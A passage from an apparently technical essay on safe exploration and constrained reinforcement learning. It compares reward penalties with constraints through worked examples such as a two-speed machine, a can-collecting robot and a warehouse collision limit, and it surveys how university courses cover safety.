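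If it goes through at step $t$ and then makes the best of what it finds, its regret after $T$ steps is:

| | Door opens from both sides | Door locks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goes through at step $t$ | $0.5\,(t-1)$ | $0.5\,(T-t+1)$ |
| Never goes through | $0.5\,T$ | 0 |

In both rows, the two regrets add up to $0.5\,T$, so whatever the robot does, its regret is at least $0.25\,T$ in one of the two worlds. No algorithm can therefore guarantee that regret grows more slowly than $T$ in both. An optimistic learner will eventually go through the door, because its upper estimate for staying in the first room falls towards 0.5 as it learns more about that room, while its estimate for the door stays high for lack of data. Normally the learner could use its next results to correct this optimism and choose differently, but it can't leave the locked room.

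Szepesvári states on page 43 that the bounds are vacuous when the diameter is infinite. He cites one algorithm, by Peter Bartlett and Ambuj Tewari, that has a regret bound for some of these cases, but it must be given a parameter of the MDP in advance. The algorithm is for weakly communicating models, in which the learner would eventually leave a state for good under every policy if there is any state from which it cannot return to it. The room with the locking door is not such a model, because the robot could have stayed in the first room forever.

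If the robot can call a rescuer who frees it after 1,000 steps on average, the diameter is finite again and the bound holds, but the bound is roughly a thousand times larger than when the door opens from both sides. Regret then includes the reward lost while waiting, which is a reasonable way to account for downtime, but it leaves out any injury or damage that the designer did not include in the reward.

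On page 44, Szepesvári describes an alternative to regret. It counts the steps on which the learner's expected future return falls short of the optimal return by more than a set margin. Some algorithms, known as PAC-MDP, keep this count low with high probability. Although the bound he gives for one of them, MorMax, contains no diameter, it does not protect against traps, because the count compares the learner with the best policy from its current state. Suppose the robot goes through the locking door on its first step, with a discount factor of 0.99. It gives up a future return of 50 points, which counts as one mistake. No policy could earn anything from then on, so the robot is behaving optimally and makes no further mistakes, even though it is trapped forever.

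The book includes states with no exit, which Szepesvári calls terminal or absorbing states on page 5 and uses to mark the end of a run. On page 14, the process restarts from a fresh initial state whenever it reaches one. This suits a game or a simulator, but a robot that has broken itself cannot restart this way.

Szepesvári's web page *Books* lists his other textbooks, including *Bandit Algorithms* (2020), written with Tor Lattimore. The standard bandit problem has only one state, so a bad choice reduces reward but can't put the learner in a worse state. The page also lists a 2003 book on adaptive controllers that he wrote with Mark French and Eric Rogers. The 2010 book's bibliography does not include this work, although Sutton and Barto recommend adaptive control as a source of guidance on safety. Szepesvári discusses constraints directly in a later essay on constrained MDPs and the reward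 hypothesis.

### Requiring a way back

In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, published two years after Szepesvári's book, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) argued that almost all exploration methods assume that any state is reachable from any other. They criticized researchers for presenting this as a harmless technical assumption, since most physical systems would break before exploring much. A helicopter that crashes while learning to fly cannot recover on its own. Szepesvári is more open about the assumption than this criticism suggests, but he discusses it as a difficulty for the proofs and does not mention machines that break.

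Moldovan and Abbeel require the learner to keep a way home. Exploration may stop at any time, for instance because the helicopter is low on fuel, and the learner must then be able to return with at least a chosen probability $\delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\beta}\big[\Pr(\text{reach home from } S_T \text{ under } \pi_r)\big] \ge \delta$$

Here $\beta$ is the learner's belief, a probability distribution over possible models $P$. $S_T$ is the learner's state when exploration stops at time $T$, and $\pi_r$ is its return policy. A higher $\delta$ means more caution, whereas $\delta$ in UCRL2 is a probability of error.

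The condition requires one return policy that works well enough across all the plausible models. Suppose the second room has two unmarked exits, one leading home and the other into a pit. A way home certainly exists, but a robot that has to guess will find it only half the time. Planning with the average model is also unsafe. Suppose the door back either always opens or never does, with equal probability. In the average model it opens on half of all attempts, so a robot that keeps trying seems certain to get home, when its true chance is 50%.

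Moldovan and Abbeel also show that a list of safe states and actions is not enough, because safety can depend on how often the learner uses an action. If each use of an action has a 1% chance of trapping the robot, the robot has a 99% chance of getting home after one use and about a 37% chance after 100. Allowing the action without limit would be dangerous, but banning it might prevent useful exploration.

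Deciding whether any policy meets the condition is NP-hard in general. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore replace the true probability of return with a lower bound that is easier to compute. They plan with the average model $\bar P$, but add a negative correction for uncertainty at each step:

$$\sigma(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \mathbb{E}_\beta\big[\min\big(0,\; P(s' \mid s,a) - \bar P(s' \mid s,a)\big)\big]$$

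Suppose the robot is 90% sure that the door always opens from the far side and gives a 10% chance that it never does. The correction is then −0.18, and the lower bound $v$ on the robot's chance of getting home satisfies $v = -0.18 + 0.9 + 0.1v$, which gives 0.8. The true chance is 0.9, so with $\delta$ set to 0.85 the robot would reject a plan to go straight through the door, even though the plan meets the original condition. The approximation never overstates safety, but it can prevent some acceptable exploration.

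The algorithm first solves an ordinary MDP to find the best return policy, and then a constrained MDP to find the best exploration policy that satisfies the lower bound. In their experiments, Moldovan and Abbeel used linear programming over state-action frequencies, the technique in Section 8.9 of Puterman's book. The learner takes one step, updates its belief and solves both problems again. The method was practical for grids of up to 50 by 100 squares. It can keep the usual bonus for trying unfamiliar actions, so the learner can be optimistic about rewards while being pessimistic about its chances of returning.

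But the robot can become confident about an untried door only if it has other evidence about that door. If it treats every door as unrelated to the others, it learns nothing about the next door from opening a hundred safely. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore allow beliefs in which uncertainty about one state is correlated with uncertainty about another, and they consider this critical for safety. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) develops the idea for a rover exploring an unknown map. The rover starts from places it knows are safe and cautiously extends the safe area using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts unmeasured values from related measurements. This method gives similar guarantees with less computation, but only when actions have deterministic effects.

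Both methods need prior knowledge that UCRL2 doesn't, such as a belief about the model or a set of safe starting points. The requirement to return home also covers only one kind of harm. A robot that knocks someone over and then drives back to its starting point still meets the requirement, so a designer who wants to limit injuries would still need a separate cost with its own limit.

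## Can a penalty in the reward replace a constraint?

A designer who wants to limit injuries could subtract points from the reward for each injury instead of adding a constraint. If the two methods always gave the same result, a textbook would lose little by leaving constraints out. A large enough penalty works as a strict ban, provided the agent can avoid injuries altogether. A penalty works less well for limiting the average number of injuries, because a fixed penalty often produces a policy that either breaks the limit or stays far below it and earns less reward than it could.

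### The reward hypothesis

Sutton and Barto state the reward hypothesis on page 53, that every goal or purpose can be treated as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. They admit this may look limiting at first, but say it has proved flexible and widely applicable. They support this with a list of examples. A walking robot earns reward for forward motion, a robot in a maze loses a point per step, and a robot that collects empty cans gets a point for each can. They suggest that the can collector could also get negative rewards when it bumps into things or when somebody yells at it.

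Csaba Szepesvári took up the question ten years after his textbook, in the blog essay *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020). He reads the hypothesis in two ways. The first is advice about research strategy, that the field will progress fastest by concentrating on problems with one objective. The second is the narrower claim that a single reward function is enough for any problem we want an agent to solve. Constraints test the narrower claim directly, because a CMDP has at least two signals and a limit, and the claim holds only if someone can merge these into one reward function.

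### From a limit to a price

The standard way to merge them is the Lagrangian. Choose a price $\lambda \ge 0$ for each unit of cost and define

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_c(\pi) - d)$$

The term $\lambda d$ is the same for every policy, so the policy that maximises $L$ is the best policy for an ordinary MDP with reward $r - \lambda c$. Any MDP algorithm in the four authors' books can find it. The designer then checks the average cost, raises $\lambda$ if the cost is above the limit or lowers it if the cost is below, and solves the MDP again.

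The two-speed machine from Puterman's method shows what can go wrong. Running fast earns 10 at a cost of 1, running slowly earns 4 at no cost, and the average cost may not exceed 0.25. The linear program ran the machine fast a quarter of the time and earned 5.5. If the machine runs fast for a share $q$ of the time, the Lagrangian is

$$L(q, \lambda) = 4 + (6 - \lambda)\,q + 0.25\,\lambda$$

| Price λ | Fast, after penalty | Slow | Best policy | Average cost | Highest value of L |
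| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | Always fast | 1 | 10 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | Always fast | 1 | 7.75 |
| 5.9 | 4.1 | 4 | Always fast | 1 | 5.575 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | Any mixture | 0 to 1 | 5.5 |
| 6.1 | 3.9 | 4 | Always slow | 0 | 5.525 |
| 9 | 1 | 4 | Always slow | 0 | 6.25 |

If the penalty is below 6, the machine always runs fast and breaks the limit. If it is above 6, the machine never runs fast and gives up reward that the limit would have allowed. At exactly 6, the two speeds are equally good, so every mixture is optimal, including the correct one and the one that runs fast all the time. No fixed penalty makes running fast a quarter of the time better than the alternatives.

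The same thing can happen in Sutton and Barto's can-collecting robot, which they model as an MDP on page 52. The robot's battery is either high or low. Searching on a low battery may empty it, in which case somebody has to rescue the robot and the reward is −3. The book leaves the probabilities as symbols. Suppose that searching takes a high battery to low on 20% of steps and empties a low battery on 10%. Suppose also that a search finds two cans on average, while waiting finds one.

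With these numbers, if the penalty for a rescue is below 3, the best policy is to keep searching when the battery is low, and the robot needs a rescue about once every 15 steps. If the penalty is above 3, the best policy is to recharge, and the robot never needs a rescue. An owner willing to rescue the robot once every 50 steps would want it to search on a low battery with a probability of about 0.63. This policy would collect 1.73 cans per step, compared with 1.67 for always recharging when the battery is low, but no fixed penalty makes it the only best policy.

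The critical penalty also depends on the battery. If a search empties a low battery on 12% of steps, the critical penalty is about 2.4, so with the book's penalty of 3 the robot recharges and never needs a rescue. With a better battery that empties on 8% of steps, the critical penalty is about 3.8, so the robot keeps searching and needs a rescue about once every 17 steps. The better battery leads to more rescues because the designer fixed the penalty and let the rescue rate vary. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, make the general point that suitable penalties depend on the transition probabilities, which a learner usually doesn't know.

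### Why duality finds the value but not the policy

Although the policies beside it are wrong, the last column of the table gives upper bounds on the best reward achievable within the limit. For any policy within the limit, $J_c(\pi) - d$ is zero or negative, so subtracting $\lambda$ times that amount cannot lower the objective. The highest value of $L$ for each $\lambda$ is therefore at least as high as the best reward within the limit. The dual problem is to find the lowest of these bounds, which here is 5.5, exactly the reward from the linear program.

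The difference between the lowest bound and the true optimum is the duality gap. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that this gap is zero for discounted CMDPs if the rewards are bounded and some policy meets every limit with some margin (Slater's condition). The result is not obvious, because the average reward is not a concave function of the policy, and non-concave problems often have a gap.

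Their proof uses state-action frequencies. Let $P(d)$ be the best reward available when the limit is $d$. Given the best policies for two different limits, some third policy has frequencies halfway between theirs, so its reward and cost are also halfway between theirs. The graph of $P$ therefore never bends upwards, and a straight line can touch it at any chosen limit while staying on or above it everywhere else. The slope of that line is the penalty weight $\lambda$.

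This also explains the ties. For the machine, $P(d) = 4 + 6d$, a straight line with a slope of 6. A penalty of 6 is therefore equally correct for limits of 0.25 and 0.75, so it does not determine which limit will be met. In any model with finitely many states and actions, the graph of $P$ consists of straight pieces that meet at corners. A fixed penalty can single out a corner, but a limit that falls between two corners produces a tie.

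Szepesvári uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that a CMDP can be solved by finding the right multiplier and maximising the merged reward. Maximising the merged reward is an ordinary MDP, which always has a deterministic optimal policy, but many CMDPs can't be solved by any deterministic policy. He compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob chooses each option a third of the time, Alice breaks even on average whatever she does, but Bob has no reason to change unless she favours some options over others. Similarly, the right policy must be optimal for the current multiplier and also give the designer no reason to change the multiplier, and maximising the merged reward ensures only the first.

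He gives another reason why a single reward is not enough. His example has two states, left and right, and looks only one step ahead. In the left state, the agent can stay and get 0 on both signals, or move right and get 1 point of reward and −1 on a second signal. In the right state, it gets 1 on both. The constraint is that the expected value of the second signal must not be negative. The best policy in the left state is to stay with probability 0.75 if the agent starts there 80% of the time, but with probability one third if it starts there 60% of the time. An ordinary MDP has one policy that is best from every starting state, so no single reward function can reproduce both answers.

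### When a fixed price works, and when duality fails

A strict ban is the easiest constraint to replace with a penalty. If the machine's cost limit is 0 instead of 0.25, any penalty above 6 per unit of cost gives exactly the right policy. In a finite model where some policy avoids the cost entirely, a large enough penalty always enforces the ban, but it may have to be very large. The delivery robot takes the stairs unless the penalty for a fall exceeds 2,500 points, because it falls on only one trip in a thousand and the stair route earns 2.5 points more per trip after deductions for scrapes. If it fell once in a million trips, the penalty would have to exceed 2.5 million points. A learner without a model also receives no penalty, whatever its size, until its first fall.

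A fixed penalty also works when extra effort brings diminishing returns. Suppose the machine has a dial $v$ from 0 to 1 instead of two speeds, earns $4 + 12v - 6v^2$, and has a cost of $v$. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of cost, the best setting is $v = 1 - \lambda/12$, so a penalty of 9 gives exactly 0.25. A penalty of 8.9 gives about 0.26, so a small error does little harm here. The graph of $P$ curves everywhere, so each slope occurs at only one point. Many robots have continuous controls like this, which may be one reason penalties often seem adequate in practice.

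In other problems, using a penalty gives the wrong optimal value as well. Suppose the two-speed machine gets a medium speed that earns 6 at a cost of 0.5, the limit is 0.5, and the owner forbids random choices. Medium is the best permitted choice. But whatever the penalty per unit of cost, either fast or slow scores higher than medium, because an equal mix of the two would earn 7 at the same cost. The lowest upper bound is 7 and the true optimum is 6, which leaves a gap of 1.

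There are practical reasons to refuse to randomise. Szepesvári points out that a website or self-driving car that acts at random raises questions about accountability and explanation. But he also shows that it can be NP-hard to decide whether any deterministic policy meets the limits. His proof treats towns as states and roads as actions, with a reward of 1 for leaving the home town. A fixed route that returns home every $m$ steps is then worth $1/(1-\gamma^m)$. If the limits force this value to equal $1/(1-\gamma^n)$, where $n$ is the number of towns, only a round trip that visits every town exactly once can meet them, and deciding whether such a trip exists is known to be NP-hard.

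Uncertainty about the model can also create a gap. In an example in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025), a transition probability can lie anywhere in a range, and the policy has to meet its limit in the worst case. The gap is zero when the range shrinks to a single value and positive otherwise. The averaging argument above fails because the worst case for one policy need not be the worst case for another, so a policy halfway between them need not have values halfway between theirs. The duality theorem therefore doesn't cover designers who want a safety margin against errors in the model.

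### Changing the price while the agent works

A changing price can do what no fixed price can. Suppose that after each period the designer adds the cost just incurred, minus 0.25, to $\lambda$:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(c_k - 0.25)\big)$$

with a step size $\eta$ of 1. The machine always picks the best speed at the current price, and it runs slowly when there is a tie. Starting from a price of 0, it runs fast for eight periods, slowly in the ninth and fast in the tenth. From then on it runs fast in every fourth period, for a long-run average cost of 0.25 and an average reward of 5.5. This is the round-robin policy that was optimal in Puterman's setting, and the machine finds it without ever using a policy that would be right on its own. If the designer froze the price at any moment, the machine would run at one speed forever.

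The penalty weight tracks how far the total cost has exceeded the limit. After 100 periods, the total cost is 31 against a limit of 25, and the weight is 6. After 1,000 periods, the total cost is 256 against a limit of 250. The excess stops growing, but later periods never offset it. Most of it comes from the first eight periods, while the weight was still rising from zero, so someone worried about harm during learning should start with a high weight.

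Researchers disagreed for a time about what such algorithms achieve. Paternain and colleagues wrote in 2019 that, under mild assumptions, algorithms that adjust the policy quickly and the multiplier slowly converge to the optimal solution. In 2020, Szepesvári objected that this arrangement leaves the policy swinging between extremes. He said nearly every paper that adjusted the two at different speeds used it, and he proposed adjusting the multiplier quickly and the policy slowly instead. In his simulation of a problem with one state and two actions, only the slower variable settled at its correct value. But even on this problem, his version converged slowly and with worrying oscillations, and he said he had not seen a complete analysis of it.

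In 2021, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, the same four researchers who wrote the 2019 paper, accepted the main point, writing that methods of this kind do not in general converge to optimal policies. The duality theorem still holds, but solving the dual problem does not by itself give a designer a policy to use.

In one example with three regions, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions it is monitoring, and as much of the remaining time as possible in the region between them. Choosing at random between the two available moves solves the problem. If the reward instead gives each region a fixed weight, the agent either ignores at least one of its duties or has no reason to prefer one policy over another.

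They fix this by making the multiplier part of the state. During training, the agent learns what to do for every combination of state and multiplier. During operation, the multiplier keeps changing according to the rule above, and the agent switches between the policies it learned. They prove that the long-run averages then meet every limit with probability 1, and that the average reward falls short of the best possible by at most $\eta B^2/2$, where $B$ bounds how far the cost in one step can be from its limit. For the machine, this bound is 0.28, but the actual shortfall is zero. The proof assumes that some policy meets every limit with a margin and that the agent's measurements of average cost are unbiased.

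In a test where the agent had to spend 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements. A standard algorithm that learns the policy and the multiplier together also met the requirements on average in the three-region example, but much less smoothly. After the multiplier crossed the critical value, the policy took about 8,000 training runs to switch, and the violation grew in the meantime.

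So the designer can solve constrained problems using only algorithms for ordinary rewards. This partly vindicates the textbooks, because they teach most of what the designer needs. But the agent no longer maximises one fixed reward function, because the reward changes as costs accumulate. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that a wide class of problems, including CMDPs, cannot be formulated with stationary rewards, which depend only on the state and action and don't change over time.

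### Which goals a single reward can express

Other researchers have asked what rewards can express in general, starting from different definitions of a goal. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, consider three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories. They prove that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. (A Markov reward depends only on the current step and not on earlier history.)

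One of their examples has two states with two actions each, and three of the four deterministic policies are acceptable. For instance, a cleaning robot might go back and forth between two rooms and be allowed to use its noisy setting in at most one of them. If the three acceptable policies all have the highest value, switching to the noisy setting in either room alone doesn't lower the value. Because rewards add up, using it in both rooms doesn't lower the value either, so the policy with the forbidden combination ties with the other three.

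Abel and colleagues also consider a looser standard, under which acceptable policies may differ in value as long as they all have a higher value than the unacceptable one. A small penalty for noise meets this standard, but a robot that maximises its reward will then never use the noisy setting, even though the owner would have allowed it in one room. The paper's results cover only deterministic policies, whereas CMDPs often need random ones. It also gives efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward function for a task or report that none exists.

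Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from preferences between probability distributions over histories. They prove that a Markov reward can represent these preferences exactly when five axioms hold:

- Completeness: any two distributions can be compared, even if the result is indifference.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
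- Independence: A is at least as good as B if and only if $pA + (1-p)C$ is at least as good as $pB + (1-p)C$, for every C and every $p$ between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step $t$ in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1.

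The first four are the standard axioms of expected utility, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The factor in the fifth may vary from step to step, so the theorem covers more than ordinary discounting.

A limit on an average violates the independence axiom of expected utility, as the two-speed machine shows. Its owner prefers always slow to always fast, because always fast breaks the limit. Suppose each option is given a weight of 0.25 in a mixture with always slow. The first mixture is still always slow, while the second runs fast a quarter of the time. Independence requires the owner to still prefer always slow, but the owner prefers the second mixture because it earns 5.5 and stays within the limit. Under expected utility, a mixture can never be better than every option in it. A penalty of 6 in the reward makes the mixture tie with always slow, but no penalty can make it better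 than both always slow and always fast.

A cap on the total in each run is different. Suppose a robot may scrape the wall at most once per run, and it can finish either with 10 points and a scrape or with 8 points and no scrape. If it hasn't scraped the wall yet, it should take the 10 points, but if it has, it should take the 8. Adding the same earlier scrape to both options reverses the preference, which the fifth axiom forbids. In this case, the designer can easily fix the problem by including the number of scrapes so far in the state and penalising the second scrape heavily.

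More generally, Bowling and colleagues note that the first four axioms are enough if the reward may depend on the whole history. The reward for a step is then the change it makes to the utility of the history. The reward hypothesis therefore holds for caps on individual runs, although the agent may need to remember the whole history. This approach does not work for limits on averages, because they violate independence, one of the first four axioms. How serious that is depends on whether independence is a reasonable requirement. It seems reasonable for someone who runs one machine once, but less so for someone who owns a thousand machines and has booked repair crews for a quarter of them.

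A designer can also trivially make any deterministic policy optimal by giving a reward of 1 for following it and 0 for anything else. But to write that reward, the designer must already know which policy solves the problem.

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study three classes of task: multi-objective, risk-sensitive and modal. For each class, they derive conditions under which a Markov reward can reproduce the task's ranking of policies, and tasks typically don't meet these conditions. Modal tasks concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. One example is an instruction to remain able to return to the starting point, which is much like Moldovan and Abbeel's rule for safe exploration. A robot that never returns collects the same rewards whether or not it could have returned, so we can't tell from the rewards along its path whether it obeyed.

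### Which risk criteria fit a Bellman recursion

Some risk-sensitive criteria work with dynamic programming almost unchanged, while others require a larger state.

Exponential utility is the friendliest case. Measure the value of an undiscounted return $G$ by $1 - e^{-kG}$, where a larger $k$ means more caution. If the next reward is $r$ and the rest of the run brings $G'$, then

$$1 - e^{-k(r + G')} = (1 - e^{-kr}) + e^{-kr}\,(1 - e^{-kG'})$$

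This has the form of a Bellman equation, with a new reward of $1 - e^{-kr}$ and a discount factor of $e^{-kr}$ that varies by step. If all rewards are nonnegative, the discount factor never exceeds 1, and the criterion satisfies all five axioms above. In runs of fixed length, a designer can make all rewards nonnegative by adding a constant to each. So the reward hypothesis can accommodate this kind of caution if the discount factor is allowed to vary. Skalse and Abate's negative results concern rewards with a fixed discount factor.

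Ordinary discounting removes this convenience. The exponent becomes $-k(r + \gamma G')$, so the caution at the next step is $k\gamma$ instead of $k$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, caution falls to 37% of its original level after 100 steps. The agent may refuse a gamble early in a run and accept the same gamble later, and the designer needs a separate value function for each step.

CVaR is harder, because the agent has to remember what has happened so far in the run. Suppose a courier robot breaks down on 10% of mornings, losing 100 points each time. Every afternoon, it can take a safe job worth 5 points or a risky one that gains 10 points with probability 0.9 and loses 10 otherwise. The designer wants to maximise its mean score on the worst 20% of days.

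| Job after a breakdown | Job after a normal morning | Mean of the worst 20% of days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | Safe | −45.0 |
| Risky | Safe | −43.5 |
| Safe | Risky | −51.5 |
| Risky | Risky | −50.0 |

The best plan is to take the risky job only after a breakdown. Days with a breakdown are in the worst 20% whatever happens in the afternoon, so only their average matters, and the risky job has the higher average. After a normal morning, the safe job prevents more bad days. A robot that knows only that it is afternoon can't follow this plan. Exponential utility avoids the problem because the loss of 100 points multiplies the expected utility of both jobs by the same number, so the choice never depends on what happened in the morning.

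The example also violates independence. For a day that is certain to include a breakdown, the criterion favours the safe job, which scores −95 against −100 for the risky one. When a breakdown is only one possibility among others, the criterion favours the risky job.

The usual remedy follows from another way of writing CVaR:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \max_b \Big\{\, b - \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, b - G)\big] \Big\}$$

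For a fixed threshold $b$, this is an expected utility in which only shortfalls below $b$ count. If the state includes the total reward so far, an ordinary MDP algorithm can find the best policy for that threshold, and the designer then searches over thresholds. For the courier, the best threshold is 5. Including the running total makes the state space much larger, because the robot has to learn what to do for every combination of situation and total.

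Applying CVaR separately at every step takes less computation and gives a recursion in the original states, but it measures a different risk from the CVaR of the total return. It would make the courier take the safe job every afternoon and score −45 instead of −43.5. Over a long run it can become very pessimistic, because each step takes the worst part of outcomes already narrowed to their worst part.

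### What the defenders of penalties get right

Penalties are simple to use. They need no new algorithm, they work with all the methods in the standard books, and they can give exactly the right answer for strict bans and smooth trade-offs. Someone also has to choose the limit in a constraint, just as someone has to choose the size of a penalty. Nobody can derive a limit of 0.25 from the mathematics any more than a penalty of 6, and a client who asks for a limit of 20% may have picked a round number.

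A penalty sometimes describes what the client wants better than a limit does. If each repair costs 400 dollars and nothing else about repairs matters, the designer should subtract 400 dollars from the reward for each one and allow as many repairs as are profitable. A limit would only lower the profit. A limit makes more sense when there is a real threshold, such as a legal maximum or the capacity of a repair crew. Looking at the multiplier is useful in either case. A client who learns that a limit means giving up 6 points to avoid one unit of damage may decide that the limit is too strict.

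Szepesvári concludes that CMDPs really are different from MDPs, and that the reward hypothesis appears limiting unless the problem has no constraints on value. But because single-objective methods can be used inside constrained ones, he also thinks researchers should prioritize understanding simpler problems. This is a reason to teach ordinary MDPs first, but not to tell students that a penalty can always replace a constraint, which his essay describes as a fallacy.

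In practice, a constraint and a penalty differ mainly in what the designer has to supply. A client can set a limit of one rescue a week for a robot and check the records to see whether it was met. The penalty that produces one rescue a week is a number of points that means nothing to the client, and the designer usually has to find it by trial and error. Abel and colleagues cite a remark by Michael Littman and others that it is hard to put a meaningful number on scuffing a wall. According to Paternain and colleagues, tuning the penalty weights can be as hard as solving the learning problem itself, because there is no simple relation between a weight and the behaviour it produces. With four requirements and ten candidate weights for each, trying every combination takes 10,000 training runs.

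In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained RL*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues contrast the reward hypothesis with stating the desired behaviour through constraints. To motivate the use of constraints, they cite unexpected behaviour by agents at OpenAI and the game company Ubisoft. Sutton and Barto themselves make a similar point on page 54, where they say that the reward should tell the agent what to achieve and not how to achieve it. A designer who keeps adjusting a penalty until the robot behaves acceptably is using the reward to control how it works, and may have to start again whenever the battery changes.

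## What do students trained only on these books learn about safety?

A student who takes a one-semester course based on Sutton and Barto's book will probably study the cliff-walking example but none of the four pages that the index lists under safety. In their preface (page xiv), Sutton and Barto recommend that such a course cover the first ten chapters in order and add other material according to taste. The pages on safety are in the last two chapters, which only their two-semester plan includes in full. The cliff-walking example is in Chapter 6, which they call the most important chapter for broader courses that use only part of the book.

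### What courses assign

Several recent courses follow this plan closely. The University of Alberta's *CMPUT 365* (2026) assigns parts of Chapters 2 to 6, 8 to 10 and 13, including the pages on the cliff-walking example, but nothing from Chapters 16 or 17. Much of its lecture material and many of its assignments come from the university's four-course *Reinforcement Learning Specialization* on Coursera, which has enrolled about 68,000 people.

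Students in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *CS 839* (2025) read only the section of Chapter 16 on video games. It starts on page 436, so the reading leaves out the passage on safe exploration in the memory controller, two pages earlier. The course has no session on safety, but students may encounter the subject in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, a paper assigned for one class.

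Stanford's CS234 has no official textbook. Its draft 2026 schedule, on the *Course Description & Logistics* page, lists three lectures on exploration and a closing lecture called "Alignment, Impacts". The University of Amsterdam's course is an exception among those that use the standard book, Sutton and Barto. According to a website of course notes, the 2025/2026 course covers Chapters 1 to 6, 8 to 11, 13, 16 and 17, which include every page indexed under safety.

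| Course | Main book and chapters | Sessions on constraints, risk or safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| University of Alberta, CMPUT 365, 2026 | Sutton and Barto, parts of 2–6, 8–10 and 13 | None |
| Coursera, four Alberta courses | Sutton and Barto | None |
| University of Wisconsin–Madison, CS 839, 2025 | Sutton and Barto, 1–6, 8, 9, 13, parts of 11 and 16 | None |
| Stanford University, CS234, 2026 | No official textbook | Closing lecture on alignment and impacts |
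| University of Amsterdam, 2025/2026 | Sutton and Barto, 1–6, 8–11, 13, 16, 17 | The book's own safety pages |
| Arizona State University, CSE 691, 2025 (Bertsekas) | His own course book | Model predictive control, minimax problems |
| Georgia Tech, ISyE 6664, 2024 (notes by Gong) | Puterman, 4, 6, 8, probably 9 and 11 | None in the notes' contents list |

Seven courses are too few to show what is typical, and a schedule doesn't record everything a lecturer says in class. The schedules show that few students learn from a single book. Sutton and Barto's book is the required text for *CSC415* (2026) at the University of Toronto Mississauga, but the course page recommends it mainly for the first three weeks. None of the seven courses uses Szepesvári's book as its main text.

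### A robot with a collision limit

An example can show what a reader of each book could do with a safety requirement. Suppose a warehouse allows its robot at most one collision per thousand trips, including training trips. The robot can make each trip fast or slowly. A fast trip earns 10 points and has a 1 in 200 chance of a collision. A slow trip earns 8 points and has a 1 in 5,000 chance.

The table shows how far each author's methods go if the reader adds nothing to them.

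| Task | Sutton and Barto | Puterman | Bertsekas | Szepesvári |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State the limit | Only as a penalty | As a long-run average | As a cap on each run | Only as a penalty |
| Solve it with a known model | Always fast or always slow | One fast trip in six | Only if collisions are predictable | Always fast or always slow |
| Learn from data | With a penalty | No | With a penalty | With a penalty |
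| Limit harm while learning | Remove actions or use a simulator | No learning | Train off-line | Limits lost reward only |
| Report tail risk | No standard measure | Variance per trip | Worst case | No standard measure |

Puterman's reader can write the limit as one line in a linear program:

$$0.005\,x(\text{fast}) + 0.0002\,x(\text{slow}) \le 0.001$$

The solution is to go fast on one trip in six, which earns an average of 8.33 points. This policy has about a 26% chance of two or more collisions in any particular thousand trips, and the warehouse manager may have meant the limit to apply to every thousand trips separately. Bertsekas's reader would be more likely to ask about this. If the limit does apply that way, even always going slowly breaks it about 2% of the time. The only way to guarantee compliance is to cancel the remaining trips after the first collision.

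That reader couldn't rely on constrained rollout, however, because a single simulated fast trip would nearly always end safely. Minimax planning would be too cautious. It assumes the worst case, so if a collision is possible on every trip, the robot would never leave its charging station.

Readers of Sutton and Barto or Szepesvári would subtract points for each collision. The best policy is to always go fast if the penalty is below about 417 points, which causes five collisions per thousand trips, and to always go slowly if it is above that. Going slowly is well within the limit and earns only 4% less than the linear program's answer, so many engineers would be happy with it. The student can check that it meets the limit by evaluating the policy again with the reward replaced by a signal of 1 for each collision.

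### Collisions during training

Training is harder, because the robot starts without knowing the collision rates. Suppose the student sets the penalty at 1,000 points and uses the ε-greedy rule with ε = 0.1. Going fast looks better until the robot has a collision, so at first it goes fast on 95% of trips and has collisions at nearly five times the permitted rate. The first collision comes after about 200 fast trips on average and usually makes going slowly look better. The robot then goes fast on 5% of trips and has about 0.44 collisions per thousand trips.

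This later rate is within the limit only because ε is small enough. With ε above one third, random choices alone would make the robot go fast on more than one trip in six, which is too many. A student who knew both collision rates could work this out in advance, but if those rates were known, the robot would hardly need to learn.

UCB1, the optimistic algorithm in Szepesvári's book, does much worse. Rewards now range from −992 to 10, so the $R$ in its exploration bonus is 992. Even after 10,000 trips, the bonus for each speed is about 60 points, while their true average rewards differ by only 2.8. So the robot goes fast on almost half of its trips and has about 25 collisions, though the limit is ten. The guarantee that regret grows slowly still holds, but it takes effect far too late to help the warehouse.

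A more careful plan would begin with slow trips and add fast ones gradually. Testing the fast speed 1,000 times causes about five collisions, so the robot must also make 5,000 slow trips to keep the average within the limit. The designer must know beforehand that slow trips are safe enough. About 3,000 slow trips without a collision would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand. Records from human drivers or an older robot might supply this evidence. At the true slow rate, however, there is about a 45% chance of at least one collision in that many trips, and the designer would need more data if one occurred.

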